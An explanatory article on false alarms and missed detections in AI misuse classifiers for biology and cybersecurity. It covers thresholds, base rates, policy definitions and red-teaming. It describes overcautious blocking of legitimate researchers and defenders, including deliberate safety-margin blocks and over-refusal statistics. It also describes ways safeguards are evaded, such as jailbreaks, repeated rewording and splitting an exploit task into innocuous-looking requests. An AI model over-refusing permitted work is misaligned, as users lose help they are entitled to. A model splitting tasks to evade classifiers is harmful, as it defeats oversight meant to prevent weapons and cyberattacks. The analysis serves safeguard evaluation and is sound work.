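# False alarms in AI misuse classifiers: setting and relaxing thresholds for biology and cybersecurity

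## How misuse classifiers work and why most of their flags can be wrong

A misuse classifier is an automated system that scores requests to an AI model, and the model's answers, for signs of harmful use. AI companies run these classifiers alongside their most capable models, mainly to keep people from getting help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both use them and have published details of how they work.

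Misuse is hard to detect because the same knowledge often serves good and bad ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen they want to protect against. A question about growing that pathogen is a dual-use request, meaning that the answer would help both legitimate and harmful projects, and its wording may not reveal which kind the user has in mind. A classifier strict enough to stop nearly all harmful requests will therefore also stop some legitimate ones, and these mistakes are called false alarms. Because harmful requests are very rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags many times over, even when the classifier is rarely wrong about any single request.

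### From a request to a score, and from a score to a flag

Engineers train a classifier on examples of allowed and disallowed content. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic wrote a list of rules that, for example, allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. It then used Claude to generate many allowed and disallowed prompts and answers, and trained classifiers on them. A trained classifier gives new text a score, which is higher the more closely the text resembles the disallowed examples.

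Some classifiers are language models separate from the one the user is talking to. Others are probes, which use the main model's internal activity. At each token (a word or piece of a word), a probe multiplies the numbers the main model computes by learned weights and adds up the results. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens at a time during training, because otherwise one stray spike could flag a whole harmless answer. Neither kind measures intent directly, so a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner who type the same words in the same context get the same score.

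The classifier flags whatever scores above a threshold. To set the threshold, developers often run the classifier on a large sample of ordinary requests, decide how many flags they can tolerate there, and accept whatever share of harmful requests the resulting threshold catches. Cunningham and colleagues set their threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) used the same procedure, in one setting allowing flags on up to 1% of harmless work sessions. One of the classifiers in that study, the language model Kimi K3, gave whole-number scores from 0 to 100, so many sessions tied and no threshold flagged exactly 1%. It flagged 23 of 3,846 harmless sessions, about 0.6%.

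The effect of a flag varies with the company and the subject. A flag may block the answer or trigger a fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a dual-use biology request to Claude Opus 5.5 goes to the older Opus 5, and the user sees a notice of the switch. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can cause a fallback.

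Flags can also affect the user's account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that accounts crossing certain risk thresholds may go to deeper automated review and in some cases to a human reviewer. OpenAI may then watch the account more closely, restrict what it can do, or suspend or ban it. Both companies also use classifiers that need little compute and whose flags only send a request on to a more careful classifier. A mistaken flag at that first stage has little effect on the user, so the errors that matter are those of the whole system.

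### The error measures and the ROC curve

If every request is either harmful or legitimate, and the classifier either flags it or does not, there are four possible outcomes. A flag on a harmful request is a true positive, and a flag on a request the policy was not meant to stop is a false positive, or false alarm. A harmful request that passes without a flag is a false negative, or missed detection, and a legitimate request that passes is a true negative. In practice, some flags are harder to categorize. Anthropic, for instance, has blocked some requests it considers very likely harmless, as a safety margin, and whether those count as false alarms depends on what the policy was meant to stop.

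The usual measures of a classifier differ mainly in their denominators. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that it flags. Each of these covers only one kind of request, so a developer can estimate both from a test set with any mix of harmful and legitimate requests. Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct. It depends on both the classifier and the base rate, which is the share of all requests that are harmful. The flag rate is the share of all requests that the classifier flags. It is the easiest to measure because nobody has to check which flags were correct.

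Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these two rates against each other for every possible threshold. It runs from 0% on both, where the classifier flags nothing, to 100% on both, where it flags everything. A good classifier's curve rises steeply at first because the classifier can catch most harmful requests while flagging few legitimate ones. Changing the threshold only moves the system along its curve, so developers need a better classifier to catch more misuse at the same false positive rate.

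In the cyber-misuse study's deployment data, one configuration detected 72.7% of harmful sessions and flagged 1.32% of harmless ones. Another detected 92.5% but flagged 6.93%, about five times as many false alarms. False positive rates also depend on the particular population of users and tasks. The first configuration flagged 0.21% of harmless sessions in one data set and 3.61% in another.

### What happens when harm is rare

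Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates the problem using a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, the test comes back positive for 99 of the 100 who are sick and about 10,000 of the 999,900 who are healthy, so someone with a positive result has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess far higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

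The same arithmetic applies to a misuse classifier. As an illustration, take an AI service that receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful requests. With a recall of 95%, the classifier flags 95 of them and misses 5. If its false positive rate is 0.05%, it also flags about 5,000 legitimate requests, and its precision is 95 out of 5,095, or about 1.9%. At a false positive rate of 0.38% there are about 38,000 false flags and precision drops to about 0.25%. In general:

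precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The table repeats the calculation with other inputs, always for 10 million requests and a recall of 95%.

| Base rate | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.38% | 95 | about 38,000 | 0.25% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
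| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% | 9,500 | about 5,000 | 66% |

Recall has little effect on precision here. A classifier that caught all 100 harmful requests, with a false positive rate of 0.05%, would still have a precision of only about 2%. Axelsson reached the same conclusion about alarms for computer break-ins. His example was a small installation that logged a million records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught all 20 needed a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms were real.

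The two false positive rates in the example come from Anthropic's own systems, but neither is an exact measurement. The 0.38% is the rise in refusals when the company added its 2025 classifiers, measured in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 conversations, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 0.05% is a flag rate from a month in which Cunningham and colleagues ran a newer system on live traffic in shadow mode, where its flags did not affect users. A flag rate reasonably approximates the false positive rate here because so few requests are harmful. In the example, 5,095 flags among 10 million requests give a flag rate of 0.051%, compared with a false positive rate of 0.05%.

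The base rate is much less certain. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* relays Wall Street Journal reporting that hundreds of people have asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons since summer 2025. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so this suggests a rate well below 1 in 100,000 for biology. But the figure counts people, not requests, and includes only the cases that were discovered. Cyber misuse may well be more common. If harmful requests are rarer than the example assumes, precision is even lower.

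A classifier's precision can be much higher in tests than in use. In a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, a classifier with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.38% has a precision of 99.6%, compared with 0.25% in the example. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-screening service, therefore also gives precision at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Even 1% is far above any plausible rate for requests about biological weapons.

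The area under the ROC curve, another common measure, can mislead in the same way. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested systems that look for AI agents under an attacker's control, a problem close to misuse detection. One detector had an area of 0.879, but with the threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, and attacks making up 2% of cases, it gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At a base rate of 0.1%, its precision was 0.4%, or about 250 false alerts for every true one. A simpler detector that matched word patterns did far better on the same data, so low precision is avoidable at a 2% base rate, though it is much harder to avoid at 1 in 100,000.

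### Blocked users, human reviewers and alarm fatigue

A classifier with 2% precision may still be worth using. How much the low precision matters depends on who has to deal with the false flags, which reach two different groups of people.

Users whose requests the classifier blocks are the larger group. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI warned users in *Path to Astra* (2026) that extra safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. These interruptions affect some users more than others. The false positive rate can be 0.05% across all traffic but very high among virologists, because most people never ask technical questions about viruses.

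The other group is the staff who review flags. In *Our commitment to community safety*, which concerns threats of violence, OpenAI describes reviewers who look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour. They may then dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer review or find grounds for a ban. If only one flag in fifty is real, reviewers will spend nearly all their time dismissing false ones.

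Alarm fatigue occurs when people who receive many uninformative alarms start responding to alarms more slowly, more weakly or not at all. The idea is best known from hospitals. Jacques and Williams (2016), in *Reducing the Safety Hazards of Monitor Alert and Alarm Fatigue*, attribute it to desensitization, because busy workers get so many alerts that they respond late or miss important ones. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from a US government patient-safety site, adds that most alerts from electronic prescribing systems have no clinical consequence, and that clinicians who get used to ignoring these also ignore the critical ones. Even accurate alarms can have this effect if they call for no intervention. Axelsson believed that computer security staff would also soon learn to ignore every alarm if precision was low, but he did not measure this.

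In the example, an automatic block stops 95 of the 100 harmful requests each day, whether there are 5,000 false flags or 38,000, because it doesn't depend on reviewers, who can tire. If the classifier only notified staff, and they acted correctly on 60% of the true flags, the system would catch 57 harmful requests, because its overall recall is the classifier's recall multiplied by the reviewers' rate of correct response. Lowering the threshold could then reduce the number caught. If it raised the classifier's recall to 98% but the extra false flags brought the reviewers' rate down to 50%, the system would catch only 49.

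Most hospital alarms require a person to respond, usually a nurse. Findings about alarm fatigue therefore apply more directly to safety reviewers, who must respond to flags, than to blocked users. Users can still weaken a block in ways that don't involve fatigue, such as rewording a request until it passes or moving to a model with fewer safeguards.

In practice, one flag often both blocks an answer and starts a review. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) explains that when OpenAI's monitors block a biology answer, an automated review follows, and people step in when needed. OpenAI expects that someone trying to build a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps, and it relies on bans as well as blocks to hinder them. If a tired reviewer dismisses a true flag, the answer stays blocked, but the person keeps their account and can keep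 trying until a request gets past the classifier.

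## Deciding which blocked requests count as false alarms

Whether a flag is a false alarm depends on the policy as well as the classifier. Suppose a security tester asks a model for a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) to try on a client's server. A flag on this request is correct if the policy bars exploits for everyone, but it is a false alarm if the policy allows them for testers whose clients have agreed to the test. Interpreting an error rate therefore requires a written definition of what the classifier should stop.

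The same goes for missed detections. In June 2026 Amazon researchers got Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released to the public, to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government put export controls on the model for over two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the episode a borderline case because weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration, and Anthropic had blocked such work only out of caution. By that account, the classifier should have flagged the work, but the miss wasn't dangerous. Someone who thinks a public model should never write exploit code would count it as a harmful miss.

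### Anthropic's four categories of cyber requests

In July 2026 Anthropic published the policy behind Fable 5's cyber classifiers, which sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended action |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses); writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
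| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws in code; responding to a break-in | Allow |

Nearly every security skill is useful to both attackers and defenders, so Anthropic asks which side gains more. It prohibits ransomware because ransomware offers attackers a great deal and defenders very little. This test doesn't decide every case. Defenders regularly use techniques for evading security software, but Anthropic prohibits those too, because they can do great harm and are common in real attacks.

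Penetration testers imitate attackers, so their activity looks the same as an attacker's. Anthropic says legitimate testing differs in who does the work and under what authorization. A classifier can't verify either from the conversation, so for now the policy blocks both attackers and authorized testers.

Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. It wants to allow the rest, because defenders gain more than attackers from learning what to fix. As those other models improve, some blocks that used to be correct become false alarms, even if the policy stays the same.

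Anthropic has also changed the policy. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model's September successor, all users may look for vulnerabilities in source code. Blocking such a request could be correct under the July policy but a false alarm under the September one. A fair comparison of the two models' error rates would score both against the same version of the policy.

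Some benign tasks closely resemble prohibited ones. For example, taking malware apart to see how it works is benign, but debugging malware is prohibited. Other harmful requests, including scams that involve no malware, are outside these classifiers' scope. If a request for a scam letter gets through, the cyber classifier has not missed a detection, though another classifier may have.

### The safety margin

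Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. The classifier's scores are imprecise, so some harmful requests score lower than they should, and the margin catches more of these. The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safeguards. A weak jailbreak may unlock only tasks inside the margin, which are unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model.

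A user with a harmless request would see a block of this kind as a mistake, but the operator intended it. Anthropic's June and July posts called these blocks false positives. Its September system card instead defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", just after saying that a wider margin will keep stopping some benign requests. Read literally, that definition excludes blocks caused by the margin, though Anthropic may have meant only uses that fall in the benign category.

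The choice can change a reported rate several times over. As an illustration, suppose a service receives a million requests and its classifier blocks 1,000 of them:

- 200 belong to categories that the policy says to allow.
- 500 are harmless requests that the policy blocks as a safety margin.
- 300 are prohibited or high-risk requests, of which 250 come from people with a legitimate purpose, such as authorized testers.

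| What counts as a false alarm | False alarms | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only blocks that the policy did not intend | 200 | 0.02% | 80% |
| Those and the safety margin | 700 | 0.07% | 30% |
| Every block on someone with a legitimate purpose | 950 | 0.095% | 5% |

Something similar may explain an apparent contradiction in Anthropic's help article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. It lists biology among the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, and says that Anthropic charges for some blocked requests in those categories. It also warns that Fable 5 blocks a large fraction of dual-use biology and is unsuitable for professional research. Both statements can be true if Anthropic doesn't count an intended block on a virologist as a false positive. The rate might also be low because few users ask about biology.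 Either way, a virologist can infer little from the rate about how often the model will block them.

Companies can avoid deciding which blocked requests are false alarms by reporting a flag rate instead. Anthropic did this when it launched the model, reporting in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions.

The narrowest count is useful to engineers because it isolates the errors that better training should remove. It would mislead if it were the only published figure, since a company could reduce it to zero by declaring every block intentional. Counting the margin as false alarms is closer to what users experience, and a company can still argue that those false alarms are justified. Ideally, companies would publish the two numbers separately. The broadest count is the hardest to produce because the company usually doesn't know which blocked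 users had a legitimate purpose.

### Why biology is harder to divide

In cybersecurity, some products, such as ransomware, have almost no defensive use. Biology has fewer such clear cases because legitimate projects often include the dangerous step itself. Making a live vaccine, for example, involves growing the pathogen. Anthropic also gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the toxic components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash.

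A single finding can also be used for opposite purposes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a grant application, drafted with Claude, for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. The applicant proposed to identify genes that the virus uses to shut down an immune defence, and to confirm that deleting one weakens the virus. Someone who wanted a more dangerous virus could use the same result to choose which gene to preserve or strengthen. Claude's classifiers did not block the work, partly because it focused explicitly on weakening the virus.

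For Fable 5, Anthropic decides which biology requests to block mostly by field and level of expertise. It allows everyday health questions and classroom biology, but blocks professional virology, toxicology and molecular design, whatever the purpose. Under this policy, a flag on a vaccine researcher's question about growing a virus counts as correct.

Earlier policies were much narrower. In 2025, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses. In 2026, the classifiers on some models still had the narrow purpose of keeping novices from making known biological weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. Anthropic found two researchers using Claude to study or redesign toxins, some of which could have become either medicines or poisons. The classifier let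 most of this work through "by design" because the compounds were new. Under Fable 5's policy, much of it would be in scope, so letting it through would count as a missed detection.

### How OpenAI draws its lines

OpenAI tests its models on severe, dual-use and benign biology requests. It is currently most concerned about novices who want to make a known pathogen. Besides training the model to refuse, it uses monitors to block practical help with dual-use laboratory work, such as troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment or improving a method for growing a toxin. These examples suggest that what OpenAI blocks depends on the kind of help requested, whereas what Anthropic blocks for Fable 5 depends more on the field.

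OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a cybersecurity request that could come from someone who wants to fix the code or someone who wants to attack a system that runs it. OpenAI prohibits data theft, malware and destructive or unauthorized testing. For GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, it also blocks large-scale automated vulnerability research and the development of chained exploits, unless the user belongs to its trusted access programme.

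OpenAI also blocks different requests for different accounts. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. In cybersecurity, this stricter setting blocks most of the dual-use work that the standard policy allows. Vetted defenders get a looser setting called Daybreak Blue. When OpenAI tested Astra on writing proof-of-concept exploits, it completed 92% of tasks with Daybreak Blue and 2.4% without it. A refusal that is correct for an ordinary account can therefore be a false alarm for a vetted one, and a single error rate for the model would combine results judged by different standards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* also describes verified access, with separate programmes for life scientists and security teams.

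Outside evaluators may disagree with a company's policy on which requests to block. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes BioTIER, a set of benign, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts that tests whether a model refuses the right ones. Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse. The other 17.1% may include requests that OpenAI meant to block and missed, as well as requests that its policy allows. SecureBio had noted that the answers an earlier model gave instead of refusing varied considerably in risk. Someone would have to sort the unrefused requests by OpenAI's own policy before treating the 17.1% as a failure rate.

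### Broad or narrow categories

The main argument for broad categories is that capable wrongdoers present themselves as ordinary researchers. Anthropic considers openly stated malice a sign that a user is not very sophisticated. Even an honest description of a project may not reveal its purpose. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

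In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application described the researchers as civilians, but the work would take place at a military institute. In another case, a researcher planned experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. The classifiers limited this work to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company estimated gave mostly clerical help.

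These cases are good evidence that wording can hide a project's purpose, but not of how often that purpose is harmful. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and says research like the chikungunya project could lead to better vaccines. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

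In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic would not have released Fable 5 to the public without broad blocking, so the realistic alternative to sending 5% of use to an older model was sending all of it there. This justifies broad blocking at launch better than it justifies keeping it, since a company can improve its classifier after release.

One argument against broad categories is that they also block the cybersecurity defenders and vaccine scientists who protect everyone else. If a defender can't get help finding a flaw, it may stay open for attackers. OpenAI acknowledges that cybersecurity restrictions have made good-faith work harder. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash from AI researchers when Fable 5 began rerouting questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

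Broad categories may also cause classifiers to block work that the policy means to allow. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organization, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine incident response, detection and forensic tasks. Anthropic's July list classifies incident response as benign, so at least some of these blocks were false alarms by the company's standard. But this is one expert's account of early tests, and it doesn't include a false alarm rate.

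Anthropic doubts that better categories can resolve the conflict. It argues that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use areas, so "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and it can safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only to trusted users. If that is right, a broad category is much easier to defend when legitimate professionals have another way to get access, because otherwise they bear most of the burden.

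### What a written definition should contain

A usable definition names each category, gives the intended action, includes examples from both sides of the line, and says who settles disputes. An entry for exploits might read:

- **Category:** writing code that exploits a software flaw.
- **Intended action:** block for general users and allow for verified testers working within an agreed scope.
- **Inside the category:** a request for a working exploit against a current product.
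- **Outside the category:** a request to fix a flaw, or to explain how a historical one worked.
- **Disputes:** a named security expert decides, and adds the case to the examples.

The intended action often needs more detail than "block" or "allow". Safety-margin blocks should have their own label so that staff can count them separately, and the entry should specify whether the action differs for verified or high-risk accounts. The most useful examples are close to the boundary between allowed and blocked requests, because people don't need help classifying obvious cases such as ransomware.

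For the August update to Fable 5's biology classifier, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the training data. It described benign uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. If test requests are labelled using the same rules, the test measures whether the classifier follows the rules, but not whether the rules are sensible. Outside experts can reveal flaws in the rules by labelling requests using their own judgement.

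Anthropic lets users report wrong blocks and invites criticism of its cyber policy by email. Someone other than the team judged on the false positive rate should decide these disputes, because that team has a reason to call a disputed block intentional. Each decision may slightly change what counts as a false alarm, so a published error rate should include the date or version of the definition used.

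## Measuring missed misuse and wrongly blocked requests

Once a company has written down what its classifier should stop, it can label requests by that definition and count the errors. Staff can find false alarms in live traffic by reviewing the flagged requests. Missed detections are much harder to find because they are mixed in with all the harmless requests that weren't flagged. In the earlier example of 10 million requests a day, the classifier misses 5 harmful ones, so reviewers would have to read about 2 million unflagged requests to find each miss. Developers therefore measure recall mostly on harmful requests that they have collected or written themselves.

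### Recall on a fixed set of harmful requests

The simplest way to measure missed misuse is to run the classifier on a labelled set of harmful requests and calculate the share it flags, known as recall. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic calculated a single recall figure across examples from the prohibited and high-risk dual-use categories of its cyber policy. The classifiers saturated the test by flagging practically everything in it, so it can still be used to detect a decline in later versions but not an improvement.

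Recall also gives every harmful request the same weight, although some misses do far more damage than others. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 631 prompts asking for toxin designs, using software to check whether each answer contained a plausible protein that was likely to be toxic. GPT-5.2 refused 42.3% of the prompts and DeepSeek-V3 refused none, yet each produced a predicted toxin for about 24% of the prompts. Across all 32 models, the rates of refusal and predicted toxins were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). One reason is that models that refused some prompts were often better at biology, so the answers they did give were more dangerous.

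The five models that refused more than 90% of the prompts produced predicted toxins for at most 1.1% of them. Software predicted the toxicity, and nobody made the proteins in a laboratory. Still, the results suggest that the same recall can leave very different amounts of risk, depending on how capable the model is.

### Recall against people who adapt

A test set is written before testing begins, but a real attacker who is blocked can change the request and try again. Recall on a fixed set therefore overstates protection against persistent attackers. In July 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Fable 5's new classifier blocked the technique behind the US export controls in over 99% of cases. That figure is recall for one known technique, and attackers who learn that it is blocked will try a different one.

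Repetition alone can also defeat a classifier with high recall. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through. An attacker then has an even chance of at least one success after 69 attempts, and a 98% chance after 400. Real attempts aren't independent. Someone who repeats the same words will probably keep failing, but someone who learns from each block can do better than these figures. Attackers also gain less from repetition if they are banned early or need help many times to finish the task.

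Red-teaming, in which testers try to get past the safeguards, comes closer to this situation. Anthropic runs an automated version in which an attacking model can make up to 400 calls to the model under test. The attacker learns which calls the safeguards blocked and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. Each task has a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files with the attacker's key, and a program checks whether the attacker achieved it, so the test measures completed attacks instead of flagged requests. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

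Anthropic also hired outside testers. One firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws, but never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 possible breaks. In one, the model found and fixed a flaw, which the policy allows. In the other ten, the testers split the task into small requests that each looked defensive or educational, without revealing the target or the overall aim. Four of these sessions led to a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps.

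Anthropic says the policy allowed each of those small requests, so a test that scored requests one at a time would record no misses, even though the testers ended up with exploits. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided, in which case Fable 5.1 gave little uplift. But the example shows that a classifier can have perfect recall on individual requests and still let through a series of requests that contributes to an attack.

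A test of whole sessions can have the same weakness as a fixed set of requests. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes software that screens plans for editing genomes, including a monitor for plans split into harmless-looking parts. The monitor caught all 120 split plans in the test, but the researchers had built those plans to exercise its two detection methods. They present the result as a check that the methods function and don't claim that the monitor is robust to splitting in general.

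A red-teaming result depends on the testers' skill, time and access, so a company should report these along with the number of breaks. Two other groups tested Fable 5.1. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts without getting anything it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use queries. These results are good evidence that breaking the safeguards takes considerable effort, but they don't show how likely a determined attacker with months to spare would be to succeed.

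### Four sources of evidence on false alarms

**Public conversations.** Developers can run a classifier on a public collection of chatbot conversations, such as WildChat, and count nearly every flag as a false alarm. This takes little effort, and outsiders can repeat it. But few people in such collections are doing professional virology or penetration testing, so a low flag rate is weak evidence about how often the classifier blocks these professionals, who are the most likely to be blocked.

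A silent trial, or shadow-mode trial, like the one Cunningham and colleagues ran, covers the service's real mix of users and tasks. It measures how often the classifier flags requests, but someone still has to grade a sample of the flags to estimate how many were false. Because the trial blocks nothing, it also can't capture what users do after a block. For example, a user who rewords a blocked question three times may set off three more flags.

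Developers can collect real sessions from professionals in a field such as cybersecurity, grade each one as allowed or not allowed under the policy, and calculate the share of allowed sessions that the classifier blocks. This gives a false positive rate for those professionals, but its accuracy depends on how accurately the sessions were graded.

User appeals supply real examples of blocked requests, often close to the boundary of the policy. They don't show how often the classifier wrongly blocks requests, because many blocked users never appeal and people with harmful aims can appeal too. A fall in appeals might mean that the classifier has improved or that the most frustrated users have left.

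### How many samples a low rate requires

If a classifier flags none of 6,000 benign requests, its true false positive rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no flags is (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 0.05%, which is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, seeing no flags would happen less than 5% of the time. When there are no flags, dividing 3 by the number of samples gives approximately the same bound.

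In the earlier example of 10 million requests a day, a classifier with no false flags on 6,000 samples could therefore still produce up to about 5,000 a day. Lowering the bound to 0.001% would take about 300,000 samples with no false flags.

The calculation assumes that the samples are independent, but those in test sets often are not. Ali and colleagues tested their software on 288 legitimate genome-editing plans and it refused none, which gives an upper bound of 1.03% on the false refusal rate. But all 288 plans came from three templates, and 280 of them came from a single template with different gene names filled in. If each template is counted as one independent sample, the upper bound rises to 63.2%. Ali and colleagues report both figures. The same problem can affect any benign test set that is expanded with many variants of a few prompts.

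### What Anthropic measured for Fable 5.1

Anthropic used graded samples of real work to measure two kinds of cyber blocks. In one test, a language model graded vulnerability-finding traffic that Anthropic's monitoring probes had picked up. Anthropic separated searches in source code, which mostly help defenders, from searches in compiled programs, which are more often an attacker's technique. Fable 5.1 blocked less of the defensive work than Fable 5, and about as much as Opus 5 did at launch.

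The other test covered defensive coding. Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and used a language model to classify which sessions were purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The policy allows this kind of work, so the blocks are false alarms even by the narrowest definition.

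A language model did the grading, so its mistakes affect the result. If it labels an attacker's session as defensive, a correct block is counted as a false alarm. If it and the classifier both flag the same unusual but legitimate work as suspicious, that work is dropped from the sample and the false alarm isn't counted. Requiring a session to be purely defensive also excludes people who do both offensive and defensive work, such as a tester who exploits a flaw and then fixes it.

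The choice of traffic also affects these measurements. A sample gathered by probes omits whatever the probes don't detect. If the classifier's own first-stage probe misses similar requests, the classifier's recall on that sample will look too high. People may also use Fable 5.1 for different tasks than they used the older models for.

Anthropic presents these results as charts comparing its models. The accompanying text omits the block rates, the number of sessions and how often the grader agreed with human experts. Readers can conclude from the charts that Fable 5.1 improved on Fable 5, but they can't estimate from the text how many security workers Fable 5.1 wrongly blocks.

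The same document does give precise over-refusal rates. Fable 5.1 refused 0% of benign requests on sensitive subjects through the API (the connection that software developers use) and 0.34% on the Claude website. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production, so the rates cover only the model's own refusals and exclude benign requests that the classifier would block.

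Comparing the same model with and without its safeguards can give another estimate of how much false alarms reduce performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, and attributes the gap to cyber safeguards acting on tasks that don't involve cybersecurity. The gap measures lost performance rather than the number of false alarms, since the fallback model may still complete a flagged task.

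Companies also report improvements without the underlying rates. OpenAI wrote in its safety overview that Astra was better than its predecessor at handling unsafe requests and avoiding unnecessary refusals, but gave no figures there for either. Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Such a cut could take the rate from 1% to 0.15% or from 0.1% to 0.015%. The 85% also covers all blocks, so judging the cut requires knowing how many of the lost blocks were correct. Anthropic has released another model since these measurements, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the results for Fable 5.1 may not apply to it.

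### RefusalBench and Youden's J

Outside tests make it possible to compare companies on the same requests. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 protein-design prompts arranged in 47 matched triples. The three prompts in each triple set essentially the same task, but the target protein belongs to a different risk tier:

- **Benign:** a human protein with no biosecurity warning.
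- **Borderline:** a protein from a priority pathogen, or from an organism that laboratories must handle at the second-highest biosafety level.
- **Dual-use:** a toxin, or a protein from an organism that requires the highest biosafety level or is on the US government's list of dangerous agents.

One triple consists of three requests for a protein that binds tightly to its target. The targets are the human protein EGFR, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and a toxin from *Staphylococcus aureus*. Because the task stays the same, differences in refusals within a triple should mostly reflect how dangerous the target seems.

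Weidener and colleagues sent every prompt to every model five times, with a neutral instruction to act as a helpful research assistant. Three AI judges, from companies with no model in the main test, classified each answer, and the majority label counted. An answer was a strict refusal if the model declined or deflected the task. On the same prompts, the strict refusal rate ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

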